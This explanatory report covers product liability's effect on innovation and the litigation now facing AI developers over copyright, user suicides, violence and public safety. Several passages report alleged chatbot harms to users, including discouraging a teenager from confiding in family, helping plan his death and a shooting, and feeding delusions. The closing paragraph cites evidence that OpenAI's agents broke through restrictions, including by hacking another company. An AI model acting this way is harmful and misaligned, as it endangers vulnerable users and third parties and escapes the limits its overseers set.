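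A hypothetical example shows how the effect of liability can change direction. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year before lawsuit costs, and a safer design would cost $3 million a year and halve the payouts.

| Expected payouts on the old design | Profit with the old design | Profit with the safer design | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $8 million | $6 million | Keep the old design |
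| $8 million | $2 million | $3 million | Switch to the safer design |
| $20 million | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $3 million | Stop selling the product |

A serious weakness of the 1993 result is that it compares different companies instead of following what happened when liability changed. Inventive companies may pay more for insurance because they sell unfamiliar products, in which case research would be raising liability costs rather than the reverse. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, but concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. He still concludes that product liability has harmed innovation, because very high costs discourage new products. But the average company in his own data was in the range where liability and research rose together.

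Galasso and Luo's earlier study, from 2017, found that after some states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell in those states compared with the others. A doctor who worries less about being sued has less reason to pay for a device that prevents injuries.

### Implants and their suppliers

Galasso and Luo (2019) found conditions in the medical implant industry under which liability does reduce innovation. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years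 and cost more than $40 million.

Suppliers of silicone for breast implants were facing similar suits. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they would not sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants were such a small part of their business that leaving the market cost them almost nothing.

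To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories. They compared categories made up mostly of implants with the rest, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the failures would not distort the result. After 1990, an implant category averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36% below the 1.54 implied by the trend in other devices. Applications to the FDA to sell new implants in the highest-risk class fell by about half on the same kind of comparison.

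Two findings suggest that the shortage of materials was an important cause of the fall in patenting. American companies' patenting fell more than that of foreign companies, which could buy materials from foreign suppliers more easily. The number of implant operations also did not fall noticeably compared with other procedures, which makes it less likely that inventors were discouraged because patients had lost confidence in implants.

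Patents on the polymers did not decline, even at DuPont. The lawsuits reduced innovation at the customers of the companies being sued, but not at those companies. The decline included the most valuable implant patents as well as the least valuable. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, though this figure does not fully count the injuries some of them might have caused.

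In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials and components from suits over finished implants. Suppliers lose this protection if they help design or make the implant, or if their material is defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting by American companies returned to its old level relative to other devices. The evidence that the Act caused this is only suggestive, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and promising to cover suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not then rise above its old level, which it might have done if inventors had merely postponed their work, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost.

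### When plaintiffs sue the maker

Suits against the companies that made the product had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by the same economists (Galasso and Luo, working paper 2024, published in an economics journal in 2026), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of suits, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the same category. This lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in the category also introduced fewer products, but their decline was smaller.

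The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and product launches recovered soon after the litigation ended. Patenting did not slow, which suggests that the companies kept inventing but waited to sell their inventions. Because plaintiffs may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective, a lawsuit over a dangerous device can lead its maker to delay a safer replacement.

The devices that did come out during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve death or injury, and the companies filed more patents related to safety. Litigation reduced the number of new products for a time, but it also directed research towards safety.

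Galasso and Luo use two quirks of regulation to test whether lawsuits caused the decline in new products or whether companies introduced fewer because the category was already in trouble. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected some injury reports for 100 product categories in a database that it did not publish, and lawsuits were less likely where less information was public. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempts many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and suits over those devices fell. Where these two sources of variation led to more lawsuits, companies also introduced fewer new products, so the lawsuits probably caused at least part of the decline.

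The study covers only leading companies, which could afford seven years in court. A start-up with one product might not survive long enough to bring out a safer version, as happened to several music companies. News coverage can also redirect research. Galasso and Luo cite their 2021 finding that coverage of accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce radiation risk.

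### Small aircraft after 1994

Congress created an unusual test of what happens when liability ends. Sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, which could involve planes built decades earlier. Viscusi estimated that liability insurance cost about $100,000 for each new plane. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability suits against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

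The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 immediately ended manufacturers' liability for about 65% of the planes in use. Lawsuits fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001 (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*). Cessna and Beech, which had left the market over liability, began building small planes again, and Piper returned from bankruptcy in 1995. Total production rose substantially. Strong growth in the American economy in the late 1990s may explain some of the increase, but the fact that manufacturers restarted production so soon after the Act passed is good evidence that liability had been keeping them out.

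In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports that losing the right to sue was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, a surprising result if liability is expected to improve safety. He and Helland studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003, comparing planes on either side of the 18-year limit before and after the Act. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accident risk at that age should come from the owner or pilot.

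Much of this came from modest changes in how often and in what conditions people flew. Owners flew the exempt planes less often, and less often at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. The size of the effect is still puzzling, because pilots already risk their own lives in a crash.

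The study was designed to exclude changes by manufacturers, so its results do not show that liability fails to make new planes safer. The Act also still allowed suits over newer planes. At a 10% annual discount rate, a dollar of damages 18 years from now costs a manufacturer 18 cents today, so Congress removed the part of liability that mattered least to the design of new planes. That may have made the Act a good trade-off.

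Liability can also reduce safety by raising the price of new products, which leads people to keep using older ones. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. People kept flying old planes or built their own from kits and plans. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. If recession and high interest rates caused some of the fall in sales, liability was responsible for less of the rise in accidents. But the mechanism is plausible wherever the new version of a product is safer than the one people already own.

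### Do reputation and regulation do the work already?

Polinsky and Shavell use findings like these to argue against product liability for many widely sold products. They argue that these products would have most of their safety without it, because customers stop buying dangerous products and regulators set standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. Tylenol's share of its market, for example, fell from 35% to 5% after poisoned capsules killed seven people in 1982. In three industries with a surge in lawsuits, researchers found no evidence that liability improved safety beyond what these two pressures achieved.

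| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability expanded between 1950 and 1988 | No measurable effect on deaths |
| Whooping cough vaccine | Suits rose from 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

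Polinsky and Shavell weigh this small benefit against the large cost of litigation. For every dollar that reaches an injured customer, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses, and some of that ends up in the price of the product. Suppose something costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, but buyers think it does only 75 cents. Without liability, they treat it as costing $10.75, which is 25 cents too little. Liability would correct this by raising the price to $11, but if legal defence adds another 40 cents, the price ends up 40 cents too high, a larger error than the original 25 cents.

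Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call this evidence surprisingly scant. They point out that Polinsky and Shavell's argument would remove ordinary negligence claims as well as strict liability, so a company could carelessly injure its customers and owe them nothing. They add that few areas of law could survive if each had to prove its benefits statistically, and they think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators far too much. They object mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer to account. Accident statistics cannot settle that moral question, and Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation.

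Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence is too weak for such a broad conclusion. The aircraft, car and vaccine studies cover companies that already faced lawsuits and then faced more of them. They cannot show what the same companies would do if nobody could sue. More than 40,000 Americans a year also died on the roads in the 1980s, and a study of total deaths could easily miss a 1% reduction, which would have saved over 400 lives a year. The car research also included five case studies of problems such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Liability was never necessary for the improvements, but it may have sped some of them up.

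A study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, cited by Viscusi, found that state laws limiting lawsuits led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Their explanation is that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people. The states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the finding makes it risky to assume that more liability always means more safety.

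### New products with hidden harms

Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies much less well to a new, lightly regulated product whose harms buyers cannot see. They acknowledge that customers will not punish a company for harms that are rare, concealed, hard to trace to the product, or years away. A large market does not solve this problem, although journalists and officials watch popular products more closely. Americans bought asbestos products for decades without understanding the danger. Customers will also do little about harm to other people, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, and Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger there. Their reasoning leaves an important role for lawsuits when reputational pressure and regulation are both weak.

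Hidden harms also make lawsuits less effective. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators do not realise how much the shield would help, a court may not either. People also cannot sue over an injury they never connect with the product, which fits the finding that device makers faced fewer suits when the FDA kept injury reports private. Requiring companies to disclose accidents could therefore strengthen both the market's response and the threat of a lawsuit.

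Courts may also treat new risks more harshly than old ones. In an experiment, Viscusi asked state judges to choose between two drugs for medical scans on a drug company's behalf. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been between zero and one in 50,000. Fifty-seven percent chose the old drug, and judges explained that a company gets less blame for a familiar danger. A company that expects this attitude in court has a reason to keep a known design even when a new one is probably safer.

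In another of his experiments, mock jurors punished a company for weighing the cost of a safety feature against the lives it would save, even though the company had used the federal road safety agency's method. Such punishment adds to the incentive Shavell described for companies to avoid researching a danger.

The implant case shows that liability can also hurt small companies by driving away the large suppliers they depend on. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in other fields, such as artificial intelligence and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many inventors are small firms that would go bankrupt if plaintiffs won. Whether a supplier withdraws should depend on how much it earns from the risky use. DuPont could abandon implants with little loss of revenue, but a supplier that gets most of its income from the risky product has good reason to stay and help make it safer.

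## Are copyright suits changing how AI models are built?

Copyright suits are the suits against AI developers that most resemble the file-sharing cases. The plaintiffs are again organised rights holders, such as record labels, newspapers and publishers, who can claim statutory damages and ask for an injunction. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, by the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (May 2026), cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies.

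To train a language model, a developer copies enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. American law permits some copying without permission as fair use. A judge considers why the defendant copied, what kind of work was copied, how much the defendant took, and whether the copying hurts the market for the original. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works instead of reproducing them. The publishers suing them call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products.

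### What judges have decided

On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled on a suit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He held that training on books was fair use because the model used them to produce new text, and that Anthropic could also scan print books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate websites to build a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use.

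Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case* that the judges reached the same conclusion without fully agreeing. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if none copies an original. Meta won because these authors had offered almost no evidence of that harm. Alsup had rejected this "market dilution" theory, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

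Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate that July, agreed with both results. He stressed that neither group of authors had shown a model producing infringing copies of their books, and that a developer whose model routinely did so might lose.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a question with good and bad answers. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that using the headnotes this way was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH;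 West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used Westlaw's material for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's own and hoped to replace the service.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages rather than creating new expression. ROSS therefore could not argue that its copying led to new writing, as chatbot developers can and Anthropic successfully did. Even so, copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

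Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) observed in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are not very creative. Copyright protects creative works more strongly, so a novelist has a stronger position on that point than Thomson Reuters did. But Jahner also noted that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a book. That competition seems to have decided the case, so authors probably need the evidence of lost sales that Chhabria found missing.

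European courts have focused on whether a finished model contains copies. European Union law has no general fair use defence, but it allows companies to copy works for computer analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that the exception for analysis did not cover storing them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim over training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer may therefore be able to avoid a British claim by training elsewhere, but the Munich reasoning applies to the model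 itself.

The largest American cases are still undecided. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. They had finished their written arguments by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.

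Authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft accuse the companies of pirating books and trading them "between them as currency" (Authors Guild, 2026). Microsoft (2026) responds that the authors struggled to substantiate the harm they fear. In the newspapers' cases, PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures can be correct, since the first measures what the models produce and the second measures what OpenAI copied to train them. Judge Stein's main task is to decide which matters more.

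### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's fair use ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. With three plaintiffs, the risk was small, because even if they had owned 20 books between them, a jury could have awarded at most $3 million. But in July 2025 Alsup certified a class action on behalf of nearly everyone whose registered books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries.

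The book owners had much more in common than the asbestos claimants whose class settlements the Supreme Court had rejected. One company had downloaded all their books from the same sites, and they could seek statutory damages without proving individual losses. The *Order on Class Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the suit "exemplifies the classic litigation that should be certified".

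Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that favours broad fair use, put the class at about 7 million books when it supported Anthropic's request to appeal. That count included duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration, and the final list had 482,460 works.

| Damages per work | 482,460 works | 7 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | $5.3 billion |
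| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion | $21.8 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |

For the works on the final list, a 2% chance of maximum damages would have had about the same expected value as the settlement. In a motion to pause the case, Anthropic (2025) complained that it faced a trial in four months and potentially billions of dollars in liability. It told the appeals court that class certification put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It agreed to settle in late August 2025, before the appeals court decided whether to hear the case.

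Anthropic was right that the pressure came more from the number of books than from the strength of any one claim, though it had chosen to download that many. The authors faced risks too, because an appeals court might have decertified the class or cut a very large award as unconstitutional.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), whereas fewer than 10% of eligible people file claims in a typical class action. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that she cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, or 6.8% of the fund. More than 90% of the fund should therefore reach authors and publishers.

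Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but not any model. It told the court that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it has sold. The copyright owners gave up only claims over past copying, so they can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic copies later.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment was slightly more than its $1.4 billion revenue for the quarter in which it settled. A year later, in the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the payment was about 9% of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic is also paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, as Silicon Canals (2026) reports. The payment had been a serious threat, but the company's growth made it manageable, even though Anthropic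 still made an operating loss that quarter.

### Bought books and licensed music

The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them. Buying and scanning the books on the list at $50 a copy would have cost Anthropic about $24 million, less than 2% of what it agreed to pay. Authors would gain little from these purchases, because a developer needs only one copy of each book and the author earns nothing if that copy is second-hand.

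Anthropic started buying and scanning print books in bulk in 2024, months before the three authors sued, so their suit did not cause the change. But other authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, and Judge Alsup noted in his ruling that Anthropic had become less keen on using pirated books for legal reasons. Anthropic probably changed its behaviour because it feared a lawsuit rather than because of a court ruling.

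Licensing also began before the main rulings. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, before The New York Times sued. It later agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years. Microsoft reportedly paid $5,000 a title for a three-year licence to some HarperCollins books. Developers would want some of these deals even without the threat of a suit, because chatbots need current news and reliable access to it. But a company that might lose in court has a reason to pay for books it could otherwise copy for free, and publishers can use each licence as evidence of a market that unlicensed copying could harm.

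Lawsuits have changed AI models most clearly in music. In June 2024, the three major record labels sued Suno and Udio, whose programs generate songs from written descriptions. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to launch a new service trained on licensed music. Udio also stopped letting users download the songs they made. Warner settled with both companies the next month, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads.

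As with Napster, the labels used lawsuits to turn unlicensed services into licensed ones, but this time they reached deals while the companies were still operating. Three labels control most popular recordings, so an AI music company can negotiate with a few owners. A language model is trained on the work of millions of writers, most of whom have little bargaining power alone, so suits over text are less likely to force developers to rebuild their models unless a court rules that training itself is illegal.

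### Do licences favour the largest developers?

Lyons (2024) predicted in *Generative AI's Napster Moment* that licensing fees could keep new companies out of AI by adding to the already high cost of computing hardware. He also expected companies with large collections of their own data to have an advantage. Google owns YouTube, for example, and Meta has its users' posts.

A licence costs about the same no matter how many customers the developer has. The News Corp deal works out at about $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but it might be more than a start-up has raised in total. Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Engine Advocacy, which represents start-ups, both filed briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. They have an interest in free data, but their position fits Lyons's prediction.

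Data may not be the main barrier to entry. A company that trains the largest models already spends billions of dollars on computing, so it could probably afford books as well. If the law continues to allow training on purchased copies, a million books at $50 each would be a one-time cost of $50 million, and the company would not need any publisher's consent. Licensing would protect large companies more if courts required permission for all training, or if publishers sold exclusive rights. It would matter most to small developers of specialised tools, which need less computing power but may depend on one owner's data.

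ROSS was such a developer. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and that ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. No judge had yet decided whether ROSS had broken the law. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes without needing a licence. So far, litigation over AI training has removed a small challenger and left the largest developers in business.

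### Can courts be too slow to rule against an industry?

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay favours AI developers. While a case is pending, businesses adopt the technology and investors put large sums into it, until a ruling against it would damage much of the economy. Courts could reasonably decide most of the legal questions either way, so a judge who fears that damage can find a defensible legal reason to avoid it. In the first months of 2026, the New York Times case went from docket entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

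Wilf-Townsend sees Alsup's ruling as an example, since it made Anthropic pay for piracy without finding that training was illegal. He hopes courts will treat training as fair use, so his criticism does not come from being on the losing side. He wants judges to decide new questions sooner, and lawmakers to set clear rules instead of waiting for private suits to produce them.

Nearly three years after The New York Times sued OpenAI, no judge has ruled on whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The Napster case shows that courts can move faster. Record labels sued Napster in December 1999, and the service shut down 19 months later, although it had tens of millions of users.

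But Napster is a weak test of the argument. It had little revenue, and few other businesses relied on it. Its users were also exchanging exact copies of songs, which was much harder to defend as fair use than training is. In Napster's time, courts deciding whether to grant an injunction generally assumed that copyright infringement caused harm that money could not repair. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision in a patent case, plaintiffs have had to prove such harm. In March 2025, a judge refused music publishers an early injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics, partly because they had not done so. This requirement could protect an AI developer even if nobody yet depended on its product.

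Other copyright cases suggest that delay protects a company only when many people have a lawful use for its product. LimeWire operated for four years after the labels sued it, and a judge still shut it down. The Betamax case took eight years. An appeals court ruled against Sony in 1981, but by the time the Supreme Court reversed that decision, millions of households owned video recorders. Nobody can tell how much this influenced the five justices in the majority. AI developers' position is more like Sony's than LimeWire's.

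In a statement filed on 1 September 2026, the United States (2026) made the economic argument to Judge Stein, urging him to treat training as fair use and warning that limiting it would hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility". Chhabria was not persuaded by a similar argument in the Meta case. He thought it ridiculous to suggest that copyright rulings would stop the technology, and reasoned that companies expecting to earn so much could find a way to pay for the books they used.

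His answer shows a gap in Wilf-Townsend's argument, which treats a ruling against developers as a threat to the whole industry. A judge can find that training was illegal and award money without ordering anyone to destroy a model. At the $750 minimum, damages for 10.8 million articles would total $8.1 billion, or possibly far less if a court counts a whole newspaper issue as one work. OpenAI and Microsoft could probably survive that. Delay therefore makes an injunction against a large developer much less likely, but it does less to rule out damages. It may even make a judge more willing to award them, because it gives the developer time to grow rich enough to pay. A small developer may not last long enough to benefit from delay. ROSS had been closed for five years when the appeals court ruled against it.

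## What have injury suits and suits to halt development done to AI developers?

People who blame an AI system for an injury often want a court to make the product safer as well as award them money. Their lawyers have borrowed much of their approach from suits against social media companies. In March 2026 those suits produced two verdicts within two days, one for a young woman in California and one for the state of New Mexico.

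### The social media verdicts

The California plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this damaged her mental health. She sued Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram, for negligent design and failure to warn. She blamed features such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

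New Mexico's case was a government suit against Meta alone. The state's attorney general claimed that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and had exposed children to sexual exploitation. On 24 March a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the penalty implies at least 75,000 violations.

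Neither verdict was large for Meta, which took in about $201 billion in 2025. The New Mexico penalty was less than a day's revenue. The smaller California verdict may matter more because it was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides value many similar claims. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

The main obstacle in both cases was Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post. Plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the platforms' design and the companies' own statements about safety. A California judge approved this approach on 9 June 2026, in response to Meta and YouTube's request for a new trial or a ruling in their favour despite the verdict. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence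 that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on it. The judge also rejected a free-speech defence under the First Amendment. A 2024 Supreme Court decision protected platforms' choices about which posts to show, but did not address harm from design features.

Meta expects to win on appeal, and it has a serious argument. The harm a feed does is hard to separate from the posts in it, because nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of blank pages. An appeals court could decide that the plaintiff was really suing over content.

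Section 230 helps chatbot developers less, because the model writes the harmful text itself. A developer could reply that the text derives from other people's writing in the training data, but the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers that argument hard to sustain when the model produces something new. The firm is not neutral, since it has represented authors suing Meta over AI training. But its point is strong, because developers in copyright cases defend training as fair use on the ground that their models create new expression. They would have trouble telling another court that the same output is someone else's.

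The First Amendment is therefore the more important defence. No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot's output is legally speech. A language model has no message of its own to express, but its users read the output as they would a person's writing, and they have a right to receive information.

### Suits over suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, that October, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human and let them have sexualised conversations with children, without adequate safeguards.

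In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The California judge later drew nearly the same distinction for Instagram.

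Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. The trial had been due to start that November. Because of the settlement, no appeals court would review Judge Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims including wrongful death, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and both negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

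OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, saying that the chatbot had urged the parents' son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The terms-of-use argument resembles the cigarette companies' claim that smokers had accepted the risk, and it is weaker when the user is a child. The repeated urging to seek help is better evidence that OpenAI took some care. It does not refute the parents' claim that the safeguards failed when he needed them most, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

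More suits followed in November 2025, some over deaths and others from users who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. In February 2026 the California courts grouped several of them so that one judge could decide the questions they share. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits from Los Angeles and one from San Francisco among the grouped suits. Grouping makes each case cheaper because the plaintiffs can share documents and expert witnesses.

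Calling the suits "product liability cases" does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is a service, the families can still claim negligence, and in most states they would lose little because courts judge design claims by a standard close to negligence. California is an exception because once a plaintiff there shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Who has to prove this matters a great deal, since OpenAI knows far more than any family does about how it built ChatGPT.

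### Suits over violence

Suits over attacks by chatbot users raise a harder question about causation, because another person chose to commit the crime. Three suits concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss all three suits. It contends that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

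OpenAI's first argument is persuasive if ChatGPT only repeated facts that the gunman could have found in a library. The argument would be much weaker if the chat logs showed that ChatGPT encouraged him or adapted a plan to his circumstances. OpenAI also has no statute like the one that protects gun makers from most suits over their customers' crimes.

A stalking victim suing as Doe says that she reported her stalker's account to OpenAI, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. Police later arrested the man on four felony counts, including assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her claims are true, this is a simpler negligence case than the shooting suits, because OpenAI would have known about a particular dangerous user and could easily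 have suspended his account.

AI tools can also harm someone through the images they make for other people. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, filed in New York, a woman alleges harm from deepfakes, realistic fake images of a real person. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes the case alongside a Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI tools. If the bill passed, OpenAI could no longer rely on its argument that ChatGPT is not a product.

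### Florida and the other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a jury counted 75,000 violations, as New Mexico's did, the maximum would be $750 million.

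Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The state attorney general's office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Such a claim can affect an executive's decisions even when the company could easily afford to pay. The record labels' suits against Napster's investors similarly frightened people who had more to lose than Napster did.

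The parties spent the first months of the case disputing which court should hear it. By July it was before a federal judge, and the state was asking to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. Keeping minors off ChatGPT fits the harms in the original suit, which was largely about children. Stopping new models would do little for a child who uses the existing one. For that request, Florida relies on newer evidence that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that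 carry out tasks on their own) had broken through restrictions, including by hacking another company. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

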